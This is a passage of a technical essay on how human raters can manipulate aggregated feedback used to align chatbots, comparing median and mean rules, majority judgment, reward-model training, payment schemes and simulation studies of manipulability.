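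The panel's honest median is 50. Karim can report anything from 0 to 50 without changing the median, because his report stays in the lower half. If he reports more than 50, the median can only rise, which he would like less. The same argument applies in reverse to Marek and Nora, and Lena already has her ideal. The exaggerated reports of 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 also have a median of 50.

A group cannot gain either. To raise the median, at least one member whose ideal is 50 or lower would have to report more than 50, and she would like the result less. However, people can still move the median by using several accounts. If Nora registers twice more and reports 90 each time, the median of the seven reports is 60.

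Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules with this protection that ask each rater only for her ideal score, treat raters alike and are efficient, meaning that no other score would be better for one rater without being worse for another. These strategyproof rules are exactly those that add fixed ballots, one fewer than there are raters, to the raters' reports and take the median of the whole list.

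The developer has some freedom in choosing the fixed ballots. With five raters, two fixed ballots at 0 and two at 100 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes that, for an odd number of raters, this median is the score that would beat any other in a majority vote. Three fixed ballots at 0 and one at 100 would give 40, the highest score that at least four of the five raters want the chatbot to reach or exceed. A developer who wants broad support before the chatbot offers opinions could use this version.

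Fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80 give 50, the same result that strategic raters reached under the mean. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call this rule the linear median. It picks the highest score y such that at least y per cent of raters want y or more. They prove that it is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional. A rule is proportional if, whenever every rater reports 0 or 100, the result is the percentage who report 100. A developer who uses the linear median gets the mean's equilibrium result from honest reports, without raters having to work out how others will exaggerate.

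Small changes to the calculation can make manipulation possible again. When the number of raters is even, the median is usually the average of the two middle reports. If a sixth rater who wants 100 joins the panel, the middle reports are 50 and 60 and the result is 55. Marek can then report 70 instead of 60 and get 60. The developer can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher.

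If the developer uses the score only to decide whether to permit a behaviour, the median works like a quota rule. When five people rate a behaviour, their median is at least 50 if and only if at least three of them rate it 50 or higher. With a cut-off of 50, a rater who wants the behaviour permitted gains nothing by raising her rating from 60 to 100. If the same cut-off applied to the mean, the extra 40 points could change the decision.

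### The limits of the median for one score

Single-peakedness can fail even when the scale looks natural. Nora might think a chatbot that gives opinions only some of the time misleads its users, and so like 100 best, then 0, and dislike everything in between. If the other four want 0, 0, 60 and 90, her honest report of 100 produces a median of 60. If she reports 0 instead, the median falls to 0, which she prefers.

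The median also ignores how far apart people are. If 51 raters want 100 and 49 want 0, the median is 100 and the mean is 51. No one here can exaggerate, so the mean would be 51 even if raters were strategic. Renault and Trannoy defend the mean on these grounds. Unlike the median, the mean always stays the same if one rater raises her ideal by ten points and another lowers his by ten. They also show that when the honest mean is 50, strategic voting in a large population can move the result by at most about 21 points, whereas the median could lie anywhere on the scale.

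Another objection to the median concerns raters who do not report honestly. Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that if all raters announce the same score, whatever it is, no single rater can change the median. If all five panel members reported 10 even though four of them wanted a much higher result, none of those four could raise the median alone, but any of them could raise the mean.

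Yamamura describes this as a choice between a strategyproof rule with some bad equilibria and a manipulable rule that leads strategic raters to the result the strategyproof rule was meant to produce. The bad equilibria seem a minor danger for a panel that votes privately, because a member who reports 10 loses nothing by reporting her true ideal instead, and may gain if others do the same. They could matter more in a public consultation where a campaign has persuaded everyone that one answer is expected.

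### Picking the option with the highest mean

When the developer compares several options, each rater can try to change the gap between them. Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, gives an example with 99 voters and a scale from 0 to 99. Ninety-eight voters rate A one point above B, which puts A ahead by 98 points in total. The last voter gives A 0 and B 99, so B wins by one point. On a scale from 0 to 100, that voter could give B 100, and B would win by two.

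If the last rater really thinks A is terrible and B excellent while everyone else is almost indifferent, some people would say that B should win. But she would have the same reason to submit these ratings if she preferred B only slightly.

In a large electorate, a rater does best by giving each option either 0 or 10, which is equivalent to casting an approval ballot. Suppose Joan prefers A to B and B to C. Her ratings matter only if two options are almost tied. Giving B more points makes it slightly more likely that B beats C, which she wants, but also that B beats A, which she does not want. The tenth point changes these chances by about as much as the first, so if giving B one point helps her, she should give it ten, and otherwise she should give it 0.

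In *Preference Intensity Representation*, Núñez and Laslier generalise this result to rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other permitted ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, rating A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0 is not extremal, because it is an equal mixture of 10, 0, 0 and 10, 10, 0. The extremal ballots give every option either 0 or 10, without giving all of them the same rating, so they correspond exactly to approval sets. Núñez and Laslier prove that two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections.

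The theorem does not hold for small electorates, where a middling rating can be best. Suppose Joan considers two situations possible. In one, the other raters have given A 10 points and B 14, with C far behind. In the other, they have given B 10 points and C 14, with A far behind. She gives A 10 and C 0. If she gives B 5, then A beats B by 20 to 19 in the first situation and B beats C by 15 to 14 in the second. If she gives B 4 or less, B at best ties with C in the second situation. If she gives B 6 or more, A at best ties with B in the first.

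Joan would need very precise expectations to exploit this. *Overstating*, an earlier working paper on the same problem, concludes that voters need not exaggerate in small electorates, but that adding grades makes little difference to which options can win.

In a large consultation, a finer scale gives a strategic rater no more power than approval marks would, and it can reduce an honest rater's influence. Suppose Joan honestly rates answer A 9 and answer B 6, which puts A ahead by three points. Someone who gives B 10 and A 0 puts B ahead by ten, outweighing three people like Joan. With approval marks, all raters who approve only one of the two answers have equal weight.

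Djukanović (2017), in *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting*, reports that some people want to abolish intermediate scores because not all voters will use the extremes to their advantage. He disagrees and thinks that voters should always be free to give "suboptimal" scores. His position has some force for AI feedback, because Joan honestly approves of both A and B, so her approvals have no influence on the choice between them, while her honest ratings have a little. The developer also learns more from ratings about how good each answer is, provided that most raters are honest.

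### Majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment to keep the information in a rating scale while making exaggeration less effective. Voters grade each option in words, such as "excellent" or "poor", and the option with the highest median grade wins. If the medians tie, officials list each tied option's grades from best to worst and compare the lists outwards from the middle. The option with the better grade in the nearest row that differs wins. If two such rows are equally near the middle, officials use the lower one.

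The protection Moulin proved for one score applies to each option's grade separately, but not to the contest between A and B. Joan, for example, wants A to win, so she would be glad if B's grade fell below what she thinks it deserves.

The median still limits what she can do in that contest. Suppose A's median is higher than B's, and she prefers B. She can lower A's median only if she honestly grades A at or above it, and raise B's only if she honestly grades B at or below it. If both were true, her grade for A would be higher than her grade for B, which contradicts her preference. So she can move at most one median in her favour. Under the mean, she can lower A's score and raise B's at the same time, unless her honest ratings are already at the ends of the scale.

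In practice this may not make much difference. Darlington spaces 99 artificial voters along a political spectrum and has them rate each candidate by how close the candidate is to them. A stands at the centre, and 59 voters prefer A while 40 prefer B. Of those 40, 15 can help B only by lowering A's median, 15 can help only by raising B's, and ten can't help at all. But if the six voters furthest from A give B the highest rating and A the lowest, B wins under both the mean and the median. Five are enough under the mean but not under the median. With grades on a six-point scale, six exaggerating voters also reverse the result under majority judgment.

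Darlington's longer paper, *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (2018), reports that 1 per cent of voters can overturn a ten-point majority by exaggerating under the mean, as can 1.4 per cent under majority judgment. Darlington favours a rival method based on majority comparisons, and the examples are artificial. In the 99-voter case, the two candidates' honest scores are close, and A's supporters never respond. If all 99 voters gave their favourite the highest rating and the other candidate the lowest, A would win by 59 to 40 under either rule. Darlington expects voters to learn this, so that a two-candidate contest would amount to a majority vote.

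Majority judgment can also override an almost unanimous preference when everybody is honest. In another of Darlington's examples, 99 voters grade two candidates from 1 to 6:

| Number of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2 | 1 |
| 49 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.99 | 3.01 |

B wins by the median although 98 of the 99 voters prefer A, because the middle voter decides both medians and she prefers B. A wins by the mean, as nearly everyone wants, but in the earlier example with 98 one-point preferences, one extreme rater could defeat all the others under the mean.

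Darlington reports that Balinski and Laraki call such cases contrived and rare, and say that approval voting has the same weakness. In their example, four of nine voters consider both X and Y above average, and four consider both below average, but all eight prefer Y. The ninth considers X slightly above average and Y slightly below. If voters approve every candidate they consider above average, X wins by five approvals to four, even though eight of the nine prefer Y. Darlington answers that voters facing only two candidates would approve only the one they preferred, and that approval ballots at least do not record the preference that the result contradicts.

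How much this matters to a developer depends on what she wants to learn. If she wants to know which of two answers people prefer, a method that can reject the choice of 98 out of 99 people is hard to defend. The order of the answers matters less when she is checking whether each one meets an agreed standard, for which she needs its median grade. Such a reversal is more likely when some raters use mainly the top of the scale and others mainly the bottom, as annotators often do.

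### Rescaling each rater's scores

Developers can try to correct for differences in how raters use the scale by rescaling each rater's scores before combining them. A simple method stretches each rater's scores so that her highest becomes 10 and her lowest 0. The 98 raters who preferred A by one point would then all give A a 10 and B a 0, and A would win by a wide margin. With only two options, rescaling turns the mean into majority rule, which is strategyproof.

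With more options, a rater can still exaggerate the scores that fall between her highest and lowest. On the original panel, rescaling turns Joan's 9, 6, 3, 0 into 10, 6.7, 3.3, 0. Rescaling everybody's ratings this way gives B a mean of about 8.5 and A a mean of about 8.1. If Joan instead reports 10, 0, 0, 0, B's mean drops to about 7.1 and A wins.

Rescaling also makes the gap between two options depend on which other options are on the form. If a rater gives A 6 and B 5 and there are no other options, rescaling changes these scores to 10 and 0. If the form also contains a terrible answer that she rates 0, A gets 10 and B about 8.3. Whoever chooses the options can therefore weaken raters' influence on the choice between A and B by adding an option that nobody wants. The developer also loses the information that a rater disliked all the answers, because her best score always becomes 10.

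Another common method, standardising, subtracts each rater's average from her scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. This gives every rater the same overall spread, but it also gives her a reason to misstate her order of preference. If Joan reports 10, 0, 0, 0, the standardised gap between A and B is 2.3. If she reports 10, 0, 5, 5, the gap grows to 2.8, because C and D now sit at her average and add nothing to the spread. To help A against B as much as possible, she has to rate C and D above B, though she likes both less. Burying under the Borda count involves the same lie, which she didn't need to tell under the plain mean.

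### Trimming extreme ratings

A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. If the panel reports honestly on how often the chatbot should give opinions and the developer discards one rating at each end, 40, 50 and 60 remain, with a mean of 50. Karim gains nothing by lowering his report from 20 to 0, since the developer discards it either way. But if Joan reports 0 instead of 40, the developer discards her 0 and includes Karim's 20, and the mean falls to about 43, much closer to her ideal. Discarding two ratings at each end would leave only the median and remove her incentive to exaggerate.

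Trimming offers similarly limited protection when the developer is picking a winner. In the case with 98 one-point preferences, discarding the highest and lowest rating of each option removes the lone rater's 0 and 99, so A wins. But if a second rater exaggerates as she does, and the remaining 97 all give A 51 and B 50, one extreme rating for each option survives the trimming and B wins by three points. The developer would have to guess how many people will exaggerate before deciding how much to trim. The developer could instead limit how far any one person can move a score, as the video-rating platform Tournesol does.

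### Scores with several dimensions

A developer may want to set several numbers together, such as how often the chatbot gives opinions and how much background it supplies. Moulin noted that single-peakedness does not carry over directly to two dimensions, and the median has no single natural extension either.

Taking the median of each dimension separately remains strategyproof if each rater's preferences are single-peaked in every dimension and what she wants in one dimension does not depend on the result in another. A rater who wants more background only if the chatbot gives opinions does not meet the second condition.

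Taking the median separately on each dimension can also produce a result that every rater likes less than some alternative. Suppose three raters each want 100 on a different one of three dimensions and 0 on the other two. The median is 0 on every dimension. If raters judge a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal, all three would prefer 33 on every dimension to 0 on every dimension.

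The geometric median avoids this problem by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the raters' reports. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. With more dimensions, each rater in effect pulls the result towards her report with the same force, however far away the report is. She gains nothing by exaggerating along the straight line from the result through her ideal, but she can gain by reporting a point in a different direction.

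Suppose three raters' ideal scores for opinions and background are (20, 20), (80, 20) and (100, 60). If they all report honestly, the geometric median is about (79, 22), which is 43.8 points from the third rater's ideal. If she reports (100, 100), it moves to about (73, 29), which is 41.4 points away. The gain is small, but it means that even raters who care only about distance from their ideal can manipulate the geometric median. Taking the median of each score separately would give (80, 20), and she could not bring that result closer to her ideal by misreporting.

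## Strategic raters when the judgements train a reward model

When raters' judgements train a reward model, the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot, and nobody counts the judgements as votes at any stage. The rule for combining them is part of the loss function, which measures how badly the reward model fits the raters' answers. That rule determines which dishonest answers would benefit a rater.

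### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model assigns each response y a numerical reward r(y). The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater prefers y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If y's reward is higher by 1, the predicted share of answers favouring y is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the share is 88 per cent. The developer chooses the rewards that minimise the sum of log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) over all comparisons, where g is the winner's reward minus the loser's.

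This method treats disagreement as noise around one true score. Halpern and colleagues explain what it does when raters really do have different preferences. They consider an ideal case in which the developer knows, for every pair, what share of raters prefer each response, and the model can give each response any reward. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Apart from a constant factor, this derivative is y's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, minus its actual average win rate, so the two must be equal. The actual average win rate is y's Borda count on a different scale, and the predicted one increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda count therefore always gets a higher reward.

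Many developers ask several raters about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Every preference share then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of its pairs in which the majority prefers it. Ranking responses by this share is called the Copeland rule.

The developer then uses the rewards to change how often the chatbot gives each response. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly rewards affect the probabilities. When β is large, a small difference in reward can greatly change how often the chatbot gives one response rather than another.

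### Burying a rival one comparison at a time

Suppose the panel compares three responses, X, Y and Z, to another prompt. Joan and Karim rank them X, Y, Z. Lena and Marek rank them Y, X, Z, and Nora ranks them Z, Y, X. Each member judges all three pairs. Joan can bury Y by picking Z over Y and answering the other two comparisons honestly:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won, all honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
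| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Comparisons won after Joan's lie | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Fitted reward | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Joan's three answers still form a consistent ranking, so a check for contradictions would not detect her lie. Whether she gains from it depends on β. Suppose the chatbot initially gives each response equally often, and she values X at 9, Y at 6 and Z at 3. With β at 10, the chatbot would give Y about 95 per cent of the time if she answered honestly. After her lie it gives X and Y equally often, and the average value she gets rises from 6.1 to 7.5. With β at 1, the lie also raises Z's share from 11 to 18 per cent, and her average value falls from 6.8 to 6.7.

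Halpern and colleagues report that near-duplicate responses, which language models readily produce, can change Bradley–Terry rewards even when every rater is honest. Near-duplicates also give a dishonest rater more chances to lie. If the panel also judged a near-copy of Z, honest judgements would put Y ahead of X by 11 wins to 10. Joan could then pick both versions of Z over Y, which would put X ahead by 10 wins to 9.

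Taking majority labels first would make many lies useless. Joan's would fail because Y would still beat Z by three members to two. But a few lies would still reverse a majority. If Marek had shared Nora's ranking, Y's honest lead over Z would have been only one vote, and Joan's false answer would have made Z the winner of that comparison, leaving all three responses with one win each.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the link to the Borda count for data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who made the judgement. They then treat reward learning as a voting rule and use existing results from social choice theory to show that annotators may have an incentive to misreport. They do not estimate how common or how large these incentives are.

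Their example of hidden context suggests who might want to lie. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms low-income students a lot. Those students can't use comparisons to report honestly how much the information matters to them, but they could promote it by ranking competing content lower than they honestly would.

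As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that estimate a range of possible scores for each response, which can reveal hidden disagreement. Marking down responses with a wide range made their models less likely to prefer responses produced by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. But the same penalty might help strategic raters, since a minority could get a response marked down by making opinion about it look more divided than it is. This is an inference that the jailbreak results do not test.

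### The damage one rater can do

A real reward model cannot set each response's reward independently, because it scores features that many responses share. A rater's judgement about one pair of responses therefore also changes the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model restricted in this way can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

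Kleine Buening and colleagues study strategic raters in a model of this kind. Each of k raters has her own weights on d known features and values a response at the weighted sum of its features. She answers n comparisons chosen in advance, with the random noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A strategic rater answers as if she had different weights. She cares about how the trained chatbot behaves, not about the estimated rewards themselves.

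The methods in their analysis estimate each rater's weights separately, so a rater can exaggerate even when she only compares responses. A rater who picks the more polite response 73 per cent of the time gets a modest estimated weight on politeness, while one who picks it 99 per cent of the time gets a large one. A rater can therefore overstate a preference just by choosing more consistently than she honestly would.

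Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two existing methods, one that maximises the raters' average value and one that maximises the value to the worst-off rater. In their example for the first method, rater 1 cares only about feature 1 and rater 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters report honestly, the total value is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If rater 1 pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, the total for a drops to 0.5, so b wins and her own value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

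A strategic rater can harm everyone else far more than she benefits. Their proof works as follows, with round numbers added. Ten raters care only about accuracy, and each gives it a weight of 1. An eleventh cares only about one other feature. The largest weight a rater may report is 10. Response a scores 0.98 for accuracy and 0 on everything else. Response b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 on the eleventh rater's feature and 0.99 for a kind of formatting that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater reports a weight of 10 on formatting, b beats a by 9.9 points to 9.8. She gains 0.1 on the feature she cares about, while the other ten each lose 0.98 in accuracy.

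This example works only if one rater's maximum weight matches the combined weights of all the others. The lie would fail if the developer capped reported weights at 2 or rescaled every rater's weights to the same total. The example shows how bad the worst case can be without such limits, but it does not show what one annotator among thousands could normally achieve.

They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total value, however many comparisons it collects. The proof treats the training problem as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. Suppose each of five raters has a favourite response worth 10 to her and nothing to the others, and all five share a second choice worth 9.9 to each. The shared choice is worth 49.5 in total. A method that follows one rater,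 whether fixed or drawn at random, picks that rater's favourite and gets 10, about a fifth as much. A method that only chooses between two fixed responses does no better when everyone dislikes both.

Raters whose tastes overlap lose much less. On the original panel, always following Joan would select A, whose ratings total 35, compared with 38 for B.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

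Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this bound by assuming that the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range, independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, with a range of plausible values around the estimate. It then computes the median weight for each feature under every combination of the raters' plausible values. It scores each possible way for the chatbot to behave using the set of medians that gives it the lowest score, and picks the one that scores highest.

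If the algorithm had the exact reported weights, it would turn a feature up as far as possible when the median weight was positive and down as far as possible when it was negative. A majority vote would then decide each feature's setting. A rater who wants more politeness could only hurt herself by reporting a negative weight, and raising her report from 1 to 10 would not change the result, because both are positive. The assumption in effect splits the choice of a chatbot into separate yes-or-no questions, the kind for which quota rules are strategyproof.

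In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the weights from noisy answers, and an error can flip the sign of a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a rater can gain by lying. The bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so a hundred times as many comparisons cuts it to a tenth. It also depends on whether the comparisons she sees cover everything the chatbot might do. She still has some reason to inflate her weights, because noise is then less likely to flip their signs, but the researchers argue that this inflation cannot make the result worse for the group.

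However, features of text often constrain each other. A developer cannot get both many worked examples and a very short answer. Raters then face trade-offs between features, and the proof no longer applies.

The median weight can also differ from the one that is best on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their algorithm approaches the best average result as raters and comparisons increase, but only if the median weight approaches the mean, which it won't if opinion is lopsided. If 80 per cent of customers give information about grants a weight of −0.1 and 20 per cent give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.12 and the median is −0.1. The algorithm would remove the information, however many customers took part.

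### Training on ratings or acceptability marks

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results for comparisons. The conclusions about ratings and acceptability marks are inferences from what each kind of model estimates.

A developer who has ratings can fit the reward model by choosing rewards that minimise the sum of squared errors, (rating − reward)². For a single response, the best choice is the mean of its ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, least-squares regression likewise converges to the average value across raters. The reward model is therefore vulnerable to exaggerated ratings, as the mean is.

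Acceptability marks lead to an approval rate. If the model predicts the probability that a rater accepts a response, the best prediction is the share who do. The table compares what Joan can do to B on the original panel, where A, B, C and D are the four answers about assisted dying:

| Joan's misreport | Comparisons | Ratings | Acceptability marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates B 2 instead of 6, with C at 1 | She has no way to report this | B's reward falls by 0.8 | No effect unless she also withdraws her mark |
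| Withdraws her mark from B | She has no way to report this | She has no way to report this | B's approval rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent |
| Places B below C and D | B wins two fewer comparisons, and C and D win one more each | Never better than rating all three 0 if her influence is small | Adds support for C and D, which she likes less |

The entries on placing B below C and D follow from the formula for the chatbot's new probabilities. Suppose a rater has a small influence on the rewards. Let p(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives response y, u(y) the value of y to her, and ū the average value she gets from the chatbot. If the reward of y rises by a tiny amount, ū changes by that amount times β·p(y)·(u(y) − ū). She therefore wants a higher reward for every response she values more than ū, and a lower reward for every response she values less.

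She does best to rate the first group 10 and the second group 0 or, with acceptability marks, to accept the first group and reject the second. Extreme ratings and approval sets are therefore equivalent for her, as they are in large elections.

Comparisons lead Joan to lie about which answer she prefers. Picking Z over Y raises Z's reward and lowers Y's. If she likes both less than the chatbot's average answer, and the chatbot often gives Y but hardly ever gives Z, she gains more from Y's fall than she loses from Z's rise. So burying Y helped her when β was 10. When β was 1, the chatbot gave Z often enough that the two effects would have nearly cancelled for a small lie, but hers was large enough to leave her slightly worse off.

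Acceptability marks have their own weakness if the developer trains on log-odds, which is what a standard classifier produces. The log-odds of an approval rate p, ln(p/(1 − p)), change fastest near 0 and 1. If one rater in a hundred withdraws her mark, the reward falls by 0.04 when the rate drops from 51 to 50 per cent, but by 0.70, more than 17 times as much, when it drops from 99 to 98 per cent. Tactical rejections would therefore do the most damage to responses that almost everyone accepts. The developer can avoid this by using the approval rate itself as the reward, so that each mark counts equally.

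Fitting ratings by absolute error makes the model estimate the median instead of the mean, which would limit exaggeration. But this works only if the model pools several raters' judgements. If Joan is the only person rating answers in one language or on one obscure subject, her rating is the median. Acceptability marks have the same problem, because her mark alone would set the approval rate at 0 or 100 per cent.

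### The case for cardinal feedback

Some researchers argue that alignment needs cardinal data, which record how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) claims that no fine-tuning method that uses only ordinal feedback, such as comparisons, can always select the best model available. Its impossibility result covers reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

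*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that training improves some answers at the expense of others. To decide whether a large improvement on one prompt justifies a small decline on another, the developer needs to know how much each change matters to the people concerned, and comparisons do not contain this information. The paper tracks individual examples during direct preference optimisation and finds that performance on some gets steadily worse. The method makes these trade-offs without any data on which ones people would want.

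The same gap appears with a single prompt. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer X to Y by one point and 40 per cent prefer Y to X by five. Comparisons favour X, but Y is better on average by 1.4 points. Halpern and colleagues show that no method can reliably distinguish such cases using comparisons, even if raters answer with Bradley–Terry noise. They also report that, with one comparison from each rater, every method can fall short of the best average value by a factor that grows as raters become more reliable. Raters' mistakes are informative because people make more of them when they care less about the difference.

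These arguments are about information and do not show that raters with a stake in the outcome would provide it honestly. If everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the developer loses the information she wanted from the ratings. The case for cardinal feedback is therefore strongest when raters have little to gain from exaggerating, as is usually true of paid annotators.

Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn more without asking for numbers. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater, or a choice of the best of three responses, are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly she feels, though Joan could fake that too by answering quickly whenever she wanted to appear certain.

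### Paying for honest reports

Payments can make exaggeration costly. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several schemes that use them to encourage honest feedback, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss her report causes the others.

Suppose one rating point is worth one pound to each member of the original panel, and the developer picks the answer with the highest total. When everyone is honest, B beats A by 38 points to 35. Without Nora, A would have won by 31 to 28, so she pays the £3 difference. Nobody else changes the result, so nobody else pays. If Joan exaggerates and reports 10, 2, 1, 0, A wins by 36 to 34. The other four gave B 32 points and A 26, so she pays the £6 difference for a change worth only £3 to her.

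The mechanism removes Joan's incentive to lie, but it charges Nora for an honest opinion, and a public consultation could hardly do that. It also measures the strength of a preference in money, so a firm whose products the chatbot might recommend could honestly report an enormous stake and pay for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and designed their median algorithm to work without them.

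In another scheme they cite, Hao and Duan adjust raters' influence over repeated rounds to favour the most accurate. This suits questions with a right answer, but on a question like assisted dying, a developer has no accuracy to measure, and agreement with the majority would be a poor substitute.

Developers can also train a neural network to set the rule and the payments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, which comes mainly from research on auctions. Training includes a search for the lie that would benefit a participant most, and penalises the network for that benefit. The search can miss the best lies, so a mechanism may appear safe in training and fail against a more determined participant. An and Du also describe an unsolved problem in which participants lie now to influence the rule the network will learn for later rounds.

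Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments also fail against small groups. If Joan and Karim both give A 10 and every other answer 0, A wins 38 to 27. With either one of them removed, A would still win 28 to 27. Neither changes the result alone, so both get the answer they wanted and pay nothing.

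## Simulations of how often each method can be manipulated

Joan and Karim could defeat the payments by acting together. Coordinated groups can manipulate almost any voting rule in some situations, and researchers use simulations to estimate how common those situations are.

### Counting manipulable elections

A researcher generates thousands of sets of preferences, from surveys or from a mathematical model, and works out which option would win each election if everyone voted honestly. She then checks whether the people who prefer some other option to the winner could make that option win by changing their ballots while everyone else votes honestly. The method's score is the share of elections that a group can manipulate in this way. Some studies look for a single voter instead of a group.

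The original panel counts as manipulable under the Borda count, because Joan and Karim prefer A to B and can bury B. It does not count as manipulable under instant runoff, because three of the five members rank B first, so B wins however the other two vote.

Approval voting is harder to score because several approval sets can be sincere for the same preferences, so the researcher has to decide which one is honest. If she uses the members' own marks, A and B tie at four. However she breaks the tie, the losing answer's supporters can make it win by withdrawing their marks from the winner, so the panel is manipulable. If she assumes that honest raters accept only the answers they rate 8 or higher, Joan and Karim accept only A and the other three accept only B. B then wins by three to two, and Joan and Karim have no marks on B to withdraw, so the panel is no longer manipulable even though nobody's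 opinions have changed.

### Fifty-four rules compared

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on elections with three candidates. Their largest source was a series of German surveys from 1977 to 2008 in which people rated politicians, from which they built 126,637 elections. They assumed that honest voters approve every candidate they rate at or above their own average for the three, and remarked that there is no general agreement on what it means to disapprove of someone sincerely. The table gives some of the results:

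| Ballot | Rule | Elections a group could manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Instant runoff | 2% |
| Ranking | Minimax (smallest worst defeat in majority comparisons) | 15% |
| Ranking | Plurality (most first places) | 23% |
| Ranking | Borda count | 38% |
| Ranking | Anti-plurality (fewest last places) | 45% |
| Approval set | Approval count | 28% |
| Ratings | Mean | 82% |
| Ratings | Mean after rescaling each voter's scores | 30% |
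| Ratings | Majority comparisons, with rescaled ratings to settle cycles | 10% |

Approval does better here than the Borda count, which is manipulable in 38 per cent of elections, but the order depends on how many candidates honest voters accept. If they accepted only their favourite, approval would be manipulable in the same elections as plurality, or 23 per cent. If they accepted everyone except their last choice, the figure would be at least 45 per cent, because the honest result would be the same as under anti-plurality and a group would have more ways to change it, since its members could accept just one candidate.

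The results for ratings depend just as much on how people are assumed to score when they are honest. Survey respondents often leave the ends of the scale unused, so a group can usually change which candidate has the highest mean by stretching its scores. Stretching everyone's scores to the full scale in advance reduces how often this works from 82 to 30 per cent. When people are honest, the plain mean always picks the candidate with the highest total rating, while the rescaled mean and approval each do so about 95 per cent of the time. Instant runoff does so 94 per cent of the time, so by this measure it gives up little for its resistance to manipulation.

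The last two rows of the table use the same rescaled ratings, but the last row chooses the winner by majority comparisons, and its share of manipulable elections is two-thirds lower. A developer who wants the information that ratings contain could therefore collect ratings and still choose the winner by majority comparisons.

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), an earlier study of eight rules, found that approval, the Borda count and range voting (the mean of ratings) were among the most vulnerable, and instant runoff the least. Green-Armytage used "burying" for any lowering of the winner, which on an approval ballot means withdrawing a mark. By this definition, approval and range voting were vulnerable to burying more often than the Borda count, although burying is usually associated with Borda.

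Green-Armytage also reports that Nicolaus Tideman, using 87 elections, found the Borda count less manipulable than range voting, which was less manipulable than approval. Durand's 2015 thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, puts all three among the particularly manipulable methods. Instant runoff is hard for groups to manipulate in all these studies, but they do not settle whether approval is harder to manipulate than Borda.

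### How far raters agree

Green-Armytage proves a result that partly explains instant runoff's success. If one option would beat every other in a majority comparison and is also the first choice of more than a third of voters, no group can prevent it from winning. Every round before the last has at least three options, so an option with more than a third of the first places can't come last. Its supporters have no reason to desert it, and it wins the final comparison.

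Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, uses a simple model to study how agreement among voters affects manipulation. A fixed share of voters hold one common ranking, and the rest are spread evenly over all possible rankings. Each rule has a critical share. In large electorates, a group can almost always manipulate the result if the common ranking has less support than this, and almost never if it has more. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, extends the analysis to all the standard rules for rankings. His formulas give these critical shares:

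| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 14% | 20% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 40% | 73% |

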